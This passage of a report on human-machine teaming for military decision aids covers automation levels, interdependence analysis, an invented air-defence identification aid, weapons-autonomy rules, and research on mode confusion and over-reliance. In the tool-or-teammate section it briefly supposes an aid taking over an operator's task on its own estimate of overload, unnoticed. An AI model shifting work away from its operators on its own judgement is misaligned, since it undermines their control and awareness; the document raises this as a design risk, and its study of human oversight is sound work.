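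Defenders of levels have a good answer to the second point, since the four-stage model already gives each stage its own level and designers can rate each function separately. Mica Endsley replied in 2018 that designers still have to decide how much of each task a system performs, whatever they call that decision, and that levels let researchers compare the effects. The National Academies committee blames some of the trouble on misreading. It says Sheridan's terms began as general descriptions of how people supervise machines, and later readers wrongly took them to imply a contest between human and machine control.

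The Board's complaint about collaboration is harder to answer because "Level 4" describes an aid that suggests one label but doesn't specify whether the operator can see the reasons, correct a wrong input or tell that the aid has stopped working. Two aids at the same level could differ greatly in how easily an operator catches their mistakes. Levels are useful for comparing designs and exposing vague claims of human control, but they don't give a developer enough detail to build an aid.

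### Interdependence analysis

*Coactive Design* (2014), by Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, presents a method that starts with how the parties to a task depend on each other. Some dependence is unavoidable because neither party can do the step alone, and some is optional, as when a second opinion would make a result faster or more reliable. Conventional allocation tends to miss optional dependence, because once one party can do a step, the designer stops looking for ways the other could help.

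The analyst divides the task into steps and lists what each one requires. For every possible performer, the analyst records whether it can do the step reliably, can do it with some risk of error, can only contribute, or cannot do it. The analyst then rates the other parties as supporters, recording whether their help is impossible, necessary, or useful for speed or reliability. Each form of support that the designer chooses to keep places three requirements on both the person and the machine:

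- Each must be observable, so that the other can see its relevant status and what it knows about the task.
- Each must be predictable enough for the other to rely on when planning its own actions.
- Each must be directable, so that the other can influence what it does, whether by an order, a correction or a warning.

Johnson was on the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition team that used this approach in a DARPA robotics competition and won the simulated round in 2013. The result shows that engineers can use the method under pressure, but not how much of the team's success came from the method rather than from its skill in programming robots.

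The National Academies committee cites later work by Johnson and others that found the need for coordination grows as a technology becomes more capable, contrary to the usual hope that a better aid will need less attention. The method's table grows quickly for a large job. It also shows who could help with a step but not whether there is time, so it has to be read alongside a time budget.

### The unidentified aircraft, step by step

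The following simplified analysis covers one task in the invented post, identifying an unknown aircraft.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can support it, and how | What must be visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one track on one aircraft | Aid | Operator, by spotting a sudden jump in height or speed | Every merged track and change of number, with the time |
| Query the aircraft by IFF | IFF equipment | Operator, by choosing where and how to query | Where the equipment is listening, which codes it holds, any fault |
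| Tell whether it is climbing | Either | Aid, by drawing the trend; operator, by questioning an odd reading | Heights from recent sweeps and the age of the newest |
| Match it to a flight | Aid, for flights on its list; neither alone, for a late one | Operator, by ringing the civil controllers and entering the answer | Which flights the aid compared and how old its list is |
| Challenge it by radio | Operator | Aid, by showing the frequency and timing the calls | To the aid: whether anyone replied |
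| Choose a label | Operator; the aid may propose one | Aid, by listing evidence for and against | The reasons, the missing evidence and who set the present label |

The Vincennes identification supervisor needed the first item in the IFF row's last column, where the equipment was listening.

In the radio row, the aid lacks information that the operator has. If the pilot answers and the operator does not record it, the aid will keep treating the aircraft as silent and counting that as evidence of an attack. The console could have a single key for "aircraft replied", and the aid could list the radio result as unknown until someone presses it. A designer who thought only about what to show the operator would probably miss this problem.

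Identifying the late flight unavoidably depends on both the operator and the aid. The operator can ring the controllers, who know about the flight, and the aid can instantly compare their answer with the track. The operator must therefore be able to direct the aid by adding a flight or rejecting a match.

From the table, the designer can write the role in two sentences. The aid keeps the track, draws its height history, compares it with known flights and proposes a label with reasons. The operator questions the aircraft and the controllers, chooses the label and asks for any permission to engage. These invented requirements make parts of that role testable:

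1. **Evidence.** With each proposed label, the aid shall show the heights from the last five sweeps, the state of the IFF equipment and the age of the flight list. In a simulator, nine out of ten trained operators shall correctly report a climb or descent within five seconds.
2. **Consent.** The aid shall not change a label, or send one to another post, until an operator accepts it. A tester leaves every proposal unanswered for a full session and checks that no label has changed.
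3. **Silence.** The aid shall propose no label if it has fewer than three sweeps of height data, or if it has neither a working IFF query nor a current flight list. It shall show "not assessed" and the reason, so that nobody mistakes silence for reassurance. A tester creates each condition and counts any proposal as a failure.
4. **Failure.** If the aid stops, the console shall mark its proposals as out of date within two seconds, and the radar picture, IFF controls and radios shall keep working. The duty falls on the console because a program that has crashed can't announce it. A tester stops the aid without warning in the middle of an identification.

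### Teammate or tool

Interdependence analysis treats software as a party to the work, which again raises the question of whether to call it a "teammate". The National Academies committee concedes that current AI falls substantially short of being an effective teammate, but it wants to keep the word because the criteria for a good teammate give designers something to aim at. It also points to the military's long history of working with animals. A search dog is part of a rescue team even though it does not search the way a person does, so an AI system need not imitate a person to be a teammate.

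The committee cites points from 2005 and 2007 similar to Ben Shneiderman's later objection that the word misleads users. It also describes a measure, "teammate-likeness", that supports the critics more than its inventors probably intended. The measure captures how far an operator sees software as benevolent, altruistic and emotive, among other qualities, rather than as a mere tool. An operator could rate an aid highly on all of these even if its labels were no better than before. The committee also reports that nobody has yet built a model to quantify how much each team characteristic matters, so its own case for the metaphor rests largely on judgement.

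Recent work has moved the dispute towards who makes the choice. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025) argues that working with AI spreads the ability to choose and act between people and machines, and can leave more room for one or the other. On this view, calling the software a tool does not keep the choice in human hands, because a tool that shows three targets out of fifty has already affected what its user can choose.

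In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "meaningful human control", which they think assumes fairly simple machines and a person who manages them closely. Their alternative, "meaningful human command", is based on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose, limits and desired outcome and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They expect machines to move from tools towards teammates within such a structure, but answer "yes and no" on whether machines can meet several of its principles.

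Hepworth and colleagues' argument fits a commander with dozens of robots better than an operator with one decision aid. The commander has to delegate because no one can steer each robot by hand, whereas an aid that only proposes labels has nothing to carry out on its own initiative. Trust in mission command is also mutual and depends on competence at the particular task, which an aid has to demonstrate through test results for that task. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the concept with an imagined operation, which can clarify the idea but can't show that commanders would keep meaningful authority in practice.

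Several design choices depend on whether the designer thinks of the aid as a tool or a teammate. Suppose the operator has decided that a track is hostile, and the aid then finds a late airliner that matches it. A tool that waits for questions would add the flight to a list, while a teammate would interrupt, much as investigators thought the crew of the Gettysburg should have done to provide "forceful backup". Interrupting is clearly better here, but an aid that interrupts for every weak match would soon become a nuisance.

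The two pictures also differ on who may move work between the person and the machine. NASA researchers quoted by the committee want the operator and the aid to share their goals and reasons with each other, but they leave the operator to direct any change in who does what. Without that rule, an aid might take over a task because it estimated that the operator was overloaded, and the operator might not notice. Designers also choose the aid's tone. A chat assistant that writes "I'm confident this is an attack" encourages the operator to trust it like an experienced colleague. Operators are encouraged to check for themselves if the display instead shows five altitude readings and a missing IFF reply.

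A specification can settle all of these without using either word, by stating when the aid interrupts, who may reassign a task and how the aid indicates uncertainty. The choice of word then matters mainly for training and marketing, where Shneiderman's worry about false expectations applies most.

### What official rules ask of the interface

The current version of the main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets three requirements for the interface of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Trained operators must find it readily understandable, for example because it clearly shows which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements come close to meaning that the system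 must be predictable, observable and directable, but the directive sets no limits on reading time or error rate, so a contractor could claim to meet all three with a status light and a manual.

The central phrase, an "appropriate level" of human judgement, is even vaguer. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither this version nor the 2012 one makes clear what that level is or who decides it.

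The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions that alert operators to potential targets or rank the targets they have selected. An identification aid built into a missile battery would therefore probably have to meet the interface rules, but the same software on a separate headquarters screen might not. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would close this gap by treating the whole chain from data to engagement as a weapon system.

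Senior officials also check the interface before some autonomous weapons enter service, but many defensive systems are exempt. One exemption covers systems that defend occupied bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they engage only equipment and an operator supervises them. A battery in automatic mode could qualify. The interface requirements would still apply, but the service buying the system would be responsible for meeting them.

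These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it as needed. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July, and Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still used the existing directive as their main example on 23 September. Anyone writing a contract should first check whether the directive has been reissued.

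NATO's working group on human control defined meaningful control as the ability to make timely, informed choices that influence an AI system and lead to the best operational outcome. The group's five conditions for such control become useful to a designer once each has a number or a test. Under NATO's 2021 AI strategy, people should also be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An identification aid therefore needs a control that removes its proposals from the screen but leaves the radar picture in place.

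### Limiting what the aid is for

A well-designed interface can't make up for crews using an aid on the wrong problem. The American directive requires AI in weapons to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a CSET report on aids for operational commanders, found that products on the market often don't clearly distinguish between describing a battle, planning it and predicting its outcome. It also notes that few tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated, except those based on physics.

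CSET advises commanders to decide when, where and in what context their forces may use an aid. An aid trained on data from one setting is likely to fail in a meaningfully different one. A commander might therefore permit the invented aid to be used only for single aircraft within 60 km of this airfield, and only while its flight list is current. If the post moves to a coast with different air routes, the permission should lapse until someone has tested the aid there.

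The report also recommends formal qualifications for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and records of software flaws and user mistakes. It recommends that forces be ready to adjust the software's settings as conditions and their risk tolerance change. That is sensible, but each new setting is also a new mode. If the night watch makes the aid quicker to propose "hostile" during a raid, the day watch needs to see the change on the screen.

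CSET's distinction between physical and human prediction affects which labels an aid should propose. An aid can use an aircraft's speed and heading to project its position in three minutes, with a stated margin of error. The pilot's intent is harder to predict, because there is little direct data on it and no model can remove all the uncertainty. "Hostile" is partly a claim about intent, so a cautious specification would let the aid propose "matches a late flight" or "matches no known flight" and leave "hostile" to the operator. It might make an exception for ballistic missiles, whose paths differ so much from an aircraft's that the aid can identify them largely from their motion.

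## Finding mode confusion and automation surprise before fielding

An operator may be unable to tell which mode an aid is in, even when the specification defines what the aid does in each mode. Crews often discover this problem in service, and sometimes in an accident. Designers can find many of these problems earlier, because mode confusion follows a regular pattern and a computer can do part of the search.

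### How an operator loses track of the system

Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, conclude from their studies of airline pilots that surprises are most likely when the automation acts without an instruction immediately beforehand, the operator does not fully understand how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next. An automatic mode change does little harm if the operator expected it or notices it at once.

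The system starts some mode changes itself. On the Boeing 737-300, an autopilot holding a set rate of climb switches to another mode if the climb takes the airspeed out of its target range. The rate of climb can then change sharply even though neither pilot has touched anything.

Some mode changes are side effects of something the operator did for a different reason. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe one that contributed to an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines went to idle and the autopilot ignored any altitude limits the crew had programmed. Pilots could enter it by pulling one of two knobs under the right conditions, or just by selecting a lower altitude when the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude. The pilot apparently did not realise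 that the aircraft was that close. The crew discovered the mode ten seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle.

Woods and Sarter found that crews generally notice a mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. They see the aircraft fly through its assigned altitude, for example, and only then look for the reason, which may leave too little time to recover. Woods and Sarter also cite a 1997 work by Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings on training. Pilots needed to know more as automation increased, because their job had become managing the automation and handling whatever it could not, but airlines and manufacturers seemed to expect that they would need less training.

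### The evidence from airline cockpits

To find out what surprised pilots, Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. They described 28 problems with mode changes that nobody had commanded, and 38 with the logic of the function that calculates climbs and descents. In one case, air traffic control told the crew to cruise at a lower altitude than planned, but the crew did not update the cruise altitude in the computer. The aircraft later flew level past the point where it should have started down, and slowed from 280 to 190 knots while the crew worked out why.

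Only 15% of the pilots replied, and those with a story to tell were probably more likely to reply. Sarter and Woods therefore also had 20 pilots fly an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with events chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge. Fourteen had an average of about 1,000 hours in highly automated airliners, and six were finishing their training.

Most of the pilots handled routine tasks well. Just before take-off, the researchers asked them how they would abort at 40 knots. Sixteen did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle, which, if left on, would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back. Of the four who did mention it, one thought it was just standard procedure and did not know what it was for. Seven pilots could not name any way to leave the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the landing beams. When the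 researchers switched off one of those beams, some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking at the display where the guidance had disappeared.

Some of these results come from asking pilots what they would do, and in a real flight a pilot might feel the throttles moving and hold them back. Two participants said they would do this, but Sarter and Woods doubted it because people who do not expect the throttles to move are unlikely to be ready for it. In either case, the study shows that trained pilots could operate the system without being able to predict what it would do.

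Sarter and Woods (2000), in *Team play with a powerful and independent agent*, ran full simulated missions on the newer, more advanced Airbus A320 and still found mode errors and automation surprises. Crews also seemed to have more opportunities to intervene too late or not at all, possibly because the automation did more by itself.

Better displays help less than one might hope. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quotes Boeing research in which pilots missed 30–40% of mode changes, even though the display drew a temporary green box around each one. A pilot can also look at an indication without understanding it, according to *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*.

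Most automation surprises end harmlessly. *Automation surprise* (De Boer and Hurts, 2017) surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each had about three surprises a year, or roughly one per 110 flights at the typical respondent's 28 flights a month. Fewer than 10% of the surprises put the aircraft into an undesired state, and one damaged it. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex modes and on duty periods of over eight hours.

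A second analysis of the same survey, *Models of Automation Surprise* (2017), reports that 89% of the pilots noticed the surprise themselves, while an alerting system caught 7% and a colleague 5%. It treats this as evidence that surprises come from not understanding the automation rather than from trusting it too much. The inference is weak because the survey asked pilots about surprises they remembered, so it could not include any that nobody noticed. In 63% of the events, pilots named a malfunction as a cause. The analysis counts these as misunderstandings on the grounds that aviation systems rarely fail. That assumption may well be right, but the conclusion depends heavily on it.

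Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, tested understanding more directly. They described five events in which automation had worked as designed but surprised the crew, and asked pilots to explain them. Each of the 178 pilots in the analysis received three of the five events.

| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
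|---|---|
| Overshot the approach course after a sharp turn | 83% |
| Kept climbing after the crew selected a lower altitude | 49% |
| Flew straight on after take-off despite a command to turn | 48% |
| Did not join the approach to a new runway | 29% |
| Missed the altitude limits in a programmed descent | 21% |

The first event was the easiest to explain because a pilot flying by hand from the same position would overshoot too. The last two depended on flight computer calculations that the crew could not see.

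Neither flight hours nor years of service predicted who explained the events correctly. This seems to conflict with the Dutch finding that experienced pilots had fewer surprises. Perhaps pilots learn to avoid troublesome functions without learning why they cause trouble. Sarter and Woods did find that pilots tended to stick to a small set of familiar methods.

### Does this apply to command posts?

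All of these figures come from airline pilots. The evidence from command posts is mostly a few accidents, such as the 2003 loss of a Navy F/A-18 to a Patriot battery, which aren't enough to establish a rate.

The mechanism probably carries over to command systems. Woods and Sarter found similar patterns among doctors using computerised equipment in critical care, so it is not limited to aircraft. Command posts can also meet all three conditions, for example when a crew does not know that an Aegis doctrine statement from the previous watch is still active and the display does not make this obvious.

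Feedback in a command system is likely to be worse than in a cockpit. A pilot who misses the green box can still see the aircraft fly past its altitude. A mislabelled track looks exactly like a correctly labelled one, so an operator may discover the error only after a launch, or never. Cockpit automation also has two users, who sit side by side, whereas people at several posts may be able to change the settings of an air defence network. Planning staff usually have hours to notice that a drafting tool has started to behave differently, so the cockpit findings apply best to consoles where operators work in real time.

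An armed service could start to fill the gap cheaply by giving its console operators a version of the Dutch questionnaire, in which pilots answered questions about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" The service could also plant mode changes in simulator sessions to help estimate how many surprises the operators miss.

### Comparing the system with the operator's beliefs

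Researchers including Asaf Degani and John Rushby have developed ways to search a design for mode confusion before anyone builds it. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, describes the system as one state machine and the operator's beliefs about it as another. A state machine is a list of states with rules for which event leads from one to another. A program called a model checker runs both machines through every possible sequence of events and reports any that leaves them in states that don't match.

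Rushby's example came from a NASA study in which 22 crews flew simulated missions. A captain in an MD-88 airliner had set the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off. Shortly before that altitude, the autopilot switched itself to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the function that would capture the altitude. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and with the capture function disarmed, it would no longer stop the climb at 5,000 feet. The captain saw the aircraft pass that altitude and said, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that it might overshoot had been a small window on the display, which went from "ALT" to blank.

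Rushby modeled the operator as a pilot who thinks the capture function, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot disarms it. The program found the captain's sequence in about a quarter of a second.

That result alone proves little because the problem was already known, but the next ones are more persuasive. Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had analysed the same autopilot by hand and proposed a repair. When Rushby added their repair to the model, the program found a new conflict. If the pilot told the aircraft to hold its current altitude during the climb, the repaired system disarmed the capture function, which the pilot would not expect. Rushby corrected this, and the program found a third conflict. Pressing the capture button a second time was supposed to cancel the capture, but if the aircraft had already begun levelling off, it would continue to do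 so. After one more change, the two machines agreed in all seven states they could reach.

Experiments with test pilots are more realistic than model checking, but they can cover only a small fraction of the possible sequences of events. A model checker covers all of them, but uses a much simpler model of the pilot. Rushby recommends using both methods, and does not claim that the autopilot model matched the real autopilot.

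Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture function could flip at any moment, and added a light that showed whether the function was armed. If the pilot read the light before every action, no action produced a surprise. Pilots in Boeing's research missed mode changes, which suggests that real crews will not always read the light.

Analysts can use the same technique to compare a system with its instruction manual, or an operator's beliefs about one version with the behaviour of the next. The second comparison would suit military software, since operators often keep their habits when a new version arrives.

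### A worked example with three modes

Suppose the invented air defence post has an aid that compares each unidentified aircraft with a list of known flights, which headquarters sends over a data link. The aid has three modes:

- **Live:** it uses the current list from headquarters.
- **Stored:** it uses the last list it received.
- **Off:** it makes no comparison.

If the link fails while the aid is in Live mode, the aid switches to Stored by itself. When the link returns, the aid stays in Stored until the operator switches it off and on again. The designer chose this so the list would not change while somebody was reading a result. The console has a light that shows whether the link is working.

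The operator knows about the switch to Stored and assumes that the aid switches back when the link returns.

| Event | What the aid does | What the operator expects |
|---|---|---|
| Operator switches the aid on | Goes to Live if the link works, otherwise to Stored | The same |
| Operator switches the aid off | Goes to Off | The same |
| Link fails | Goes from Live to Stored, or stays Off | The same |
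| Link returns | Stays in its present mode | Goes from Stored to Live, or stays Off |

The analyst now runs both descriptions together, starting with the link working and the aid in Live. This example is small enough to search by hand. There are four combinations in which the operator is right about the mode: Live or Off with the link working, and Stored or Off without it. Two events are possible in each, which makes eight steps to check. Seven of them lead to another combination in which the operator is right. The eighth is the last step in this path:

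| Step | Link light | Aid's actual mode | Mode the operator believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | On | Live | Live |
| Link fails | Off | Stored | Stored |
| Link returns | On | **Stored** | **Live** |

An airliner then takes off late, and headquarters adds it to the list. The aid is still using the old list, so when the aircraft appears without a working transponder, the aid displays "matches no known flight". The operator sees that the link light is on and concludes that no airliner is due, but the light, which correctly shows that the link is up, doesn't show how old the list is.

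This path disappears if the aid switches back to Live automatically when the link returns. When the search is repeated with this change, the operator's belief is right at all eight steps. To address the designer's original worry, each result can stay on the screen with the time of the list that produced it.

As in Rushby's example, a repair can cause trouble later. Suppose the next version adds a button for choosing Stored, because an enemy might feed false flights into the live list. An operator who distrusts the live list presses the button. The link then fails and returns, and the aid goes back to Live while the operator believes it is still in Stored. The aid therefore has to record whether a person or a link failure put it into Stored, and return to Live only if it was a link failure. The designer should repeat the search after that change as well.

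### What the search can miss

The search's usefulness depends on how accurately the analyst describes operators' beliefs. If every operator at the post had learned to switch the aid off and on after a link failure, the first conflict would rarely matter. If some operators thought that Stored mode made no comparisons, the search would not find the problem. Rushby suggests deriving beliefs from training material and human factors specialists. Simulation interviews are another good source if they include questions about what the aid will do next.

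The method also leaves out attention, fatigue and the difficulty of remembering how a system works, and it doesn't cover time unless the analyst adds it. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combined the search with a simulation of pilots and aircraft over time, aiming to find surprises early in a design.

Analysts also need to sort the conflicts that model checking finds. *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking* (Byrnes and Sturton, 2019) applied the method to car automation and found 52 mode changes that broke at least one of its rules for keeping the driver informed. This count does not show how many would confuse a driver. Another 23 mode changes were ambiguous because of three underlying ambiguities in the specification, so two manufacturers could follow it and build cars that behave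 differently. A military buyer with several contractors would want to find such gaps before signing contracts, when they are cheap to correct.

### What counts as a mode in a learned system

Engineers can list the modes of a rule-based aid from its design. This is harder for an aid that learned from examples, such as an image classifier or a language model. The idea of a mode can reasonably be extended to such systems, but much less evidence supports it there than in cockpits.

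Some of an AI assistant's modes are easy to list once someone thinks of them as modes. Its answer to "what do we know about this track?" depends on the model version, an administrator's standing instructions and the data feeds it can reach. An assistant with two versions in use, three sets of instructions and four feeds that may each be up or down has 2 × 3 × 16 = 96 combinations. It can respond differently to the same question in each, and the screen may look identical in all of them.

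The most obvious hidden change is an update to the model. The 737-300 pilots had an early form of this problem, because three slightly different versions of the flight computer's software were in use during the survey. They made 54 reports of the computer rejecting an entry because the required format depended on the version. These rejections often happened under time pressure, and some contributed to altitude violations. The pilots at least saw an "Invalid Entry" message, but a language model accepts almost any wording, so an operator may get a fluent answer with no hint that anything has changed. For example, a watch officer might begin each shift by asking which tracks need attention. If the old version listed every unidentified aircraft within 60 km and the new one lists only those flying towards the post, the officer will not hear about one that is circling.

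Changes to instructions or feeds can have the same effect without any update. The assistant may stop mentioning missing evidence after an administrator tells it to keep its answers short. If the feed of civil departures fails, it may answer from the remaining sources in the same confident tone.

Inputs unlike the training data can surprise an operator in the same way as a mode change, even though nothing in the system has changed. A classifier that learned to recognise launchers in desert images applies the same calculations to images of snow, but its error rate may be much higher. This is not a mode under the usual definition, but the operator can no longer predict from experience what the aid will do.

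Variation between runs is even harder to fit into the definition. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two operators who ask the same question at the same moment can get different answers. In such a system, a mode determines only how likely each answer is. An operator who has seen one good answer to a question may therefore overestimate how reliably the system will give another.

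### Checks for learned aids

Change notices still work for anything that people change on purpose. They should describe the effect on the operator's work, because "version 4.2 installed" is no use to a watch officer. A better notice would be "From tonight, the summary leaves out aircraft that are not approaching." The contract has to require such notices, especially if the supplier runs the model on its own computers and can update it at any time. It should also let the post keep the old version until the watch ends. The next watch has to receive the notice too.

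A status display can show the version, the time of the last change and which feeds are working. The surrounding software should supply these details, because a language model asked about its version or feeds can produce a plausible answer without access to the facts. Developers can also add a warning for inputs that look unlike the training data. The warning is useful when it appears, but such detectors miss cases, so its absence does not show that the input resembles that data.

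Regression tests rerun a fixed set of cases after every change and compare the answers with earlier ones. They work for learned systems but need more cases than many developers might expect. If an update changes 2% of answers, a test of 50 typical cases has a 36% chance of containing none of them. About 150 cases reduce that chance to 5%. Each case also needs repeated runs. An aid that overlooks a climb in one run out of twenty has a 95% chance of passing a single run, and testers need 59 runs for a 95% chance of catching the mistake. Even a large test will not show how the aid handles situations the test doesn't include.

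In a walk-through, operators predict what the aid will do in realistic cases before they see its output. Wrong predictions show where a notice or a display has failed. Sarter and Woods used much the same approach when they asked pilots which mode indications would appear next. The method does not depend on the software's internal workings. If the aid's answers vary, operators can instead predict what it will always include and what it will never do.

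The full search for conflicts still works on the ordinary software around the learned part, but not on the learned part itself, because nobody can write its behaviour as a short list of states and rules. The analyst can let the learned part produce any permitted output at any moment and check whether the rest of the system stays within its limits. Rushby's model similarly allowed sequences of events that no real aircraft could fly. A design that passes with these extra possibilities will also pass without them.

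For the identification aid, the search could confirm that no sequence of events sends a label to another post before an operator accepts it. That result would still hold if the model were replaced, as long as the surrounding software stayed the same. It would not show that the labels were right or that the operator had a good reason for accepting them.

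## Loss of situation awareness and over-reliance: experiments and remedies

Only experiments with people can show whether operators accept an aid's labels for good reasons. In a typical experiment, participants work with an automated aid that performs well for a while and then fails or gives wrong advice. Researchers measure whether and how quickly participants notice.

### Why the leftover tasks are the hard ones

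In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) used examples from process plants and aircraft cockpits to explain why people handle such failures badly. Like Nehemiah Jordan, Bainbridge noted that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. The operator then mostly monitors the automation and takes over when it fails.

Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments published in 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored for months may be almost a beginner when taking over. By then something has usually gone wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

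Operators who control a plant by hand know its current state because they have been making decisions about it. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but an air defence officer who has three minutes to take over from an automated aid doesn't have time to do this.

Bainbridge doubted that people could properly check a computer's decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

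Bainbridge offered an argument with little new data, and the plants she discussed ran on fixed rules. Forty years later, *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) applied the argument to systems that learn. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that as automation becomes more extensive and reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to be aware of critical information and able to take over. AI worsens the problem because its logic is hard to inspect and may change, so an operator's understanding of it can go out of date.

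Endsley's analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own ratings of it. People can compensate for a weak system by watching it more closely when they think they have lost track, but they may misjudge whether they have. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their situation awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. Endsley suggests that awareness becomes more variable under automation, improving when drivers use their spare attention to look around and worsening when their minds wander.

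Endsley also described AI as "still not that intelligent", based partly on ChatGPT in 2023. That description is dated, but the conundrum does not depend on it, because better AI gives people fewer reasons to stay alert. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) similarly argues that AI intensifies the known risks of automation without changing their structure. The paper offers a conceptual model but no new data, so the case for applying older findings to AI must rest on experiments.

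### Taking over after a failure

Endsley and Esin Kiris published an early test in 1995. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system that did varying amounts of the work, and then the system failed. Those who had relied on more automation took longer to decide on their own. They also understood the situation less well, although they could still report the basic facts. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to the shift from actively working on a problem to passively receiving an answer.

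In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined that experiment with 17 others comparing degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely the results followed that ranking. A correlation of +1 would mean that the measured result rose with every step up in automation, and −1 would mean that it fell with every step.

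| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-reported workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Wickens and colleagues call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The results for workload and situation awareness had borderline statistical significance (p = 0.056 and 0.049). Designers also can't use the correlations to estimate how many seconds or errors to expect. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team had to rely on which differences were statistically significant.

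The finding that has most influenced designers concerns the boundary between software that analyses information and software that chooses an action. An analysis of six experiments that crossed this boundary found a correlation of −0.90 between the degree of automation and manual performance after a failure. The researchers concluded that operators should keep some role in choosing actions if they may have to take over. This conclusion is plausible, but only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and members of the same research team ran both.

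More recent evidence supports the general pattern, but not the size of the jump at that boundary. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had 204 Australian undergraduates manage simulated air traffic for 90 minutes. Half had an aid that highlighted pairs of aircraft flying at the same height on converging paths. The others had an aid that resolved conflicts by automatically sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. Each aid missed six of the thirty conflicts. Students with the highlighting aid resolved the missed conflicts faster, probably because they had been judging the other pairs themselves.

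The students' aid failed in a fifth of cases, which regularly reminded them to stay alert. Operators of a fielded system may wait months for its first serious mistake, so they could respond more slowly than the students did. Griffiths and colleagues also asked participants to rate their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. People resolved fewer of the conflicts the aid missed when their workload or fatigue was above their own average, and more when their trust was above average. In the group's previous experiment, rising trust had slowed people down and workload had made no difference. Supervisors therefore can't yet use such ratings to predict who will miss a failure.

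*The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports that providing both aids together could help when the more automated aid failed and the highlighting still worked. When both failed, people were worse at detecting the failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention. In an air defence post, one bad radar track could easily cause two aids to fail at once.

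The effect also occurs in ship navigation. *How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023) found in a ship simulator that an autopilot and a high workload each reduced the helmsman's situation awareness, and that the effects were additive. If a commander fills the time that automation frees with other work, both the automation and the added work can therefore reduce the operator's situation awareness.

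### Following wrong advice

In most of these experiments, the automation stopped working or missed something. A decision aid can also make a wrong recommendation, and the operator then has to notice the error even though the recommendation looks finished.

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman tested decision aids in a simulated command task in 2007. Eighteen participants had a few seconds to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. One aid only presented the relevant information. Of the other three, one ranked all the possible pairings, one listed the best few and one recommended a single pairing. All four sped up decisions when they were right. When the aids were right 80% of the time, mistakes by the three that advised on the decision reduced accuracy more than mistakes by the one that only gave information. With aids that were right only 60% of the time,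 mistakes by both types reduced accuracy. Wrong information can also mislead people, so limiting an aid to information is only a partial protection.

Mary Cummings found a similar problem in a simulation in which people redirected Tomahawk missiles in flight to new targets. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, participants who received it made worse decisions than those whose software left more of the choice to them. Like the command task, the simulation was simplified, but the decision is close to the one Maven users make when they choose a weapon for a target.

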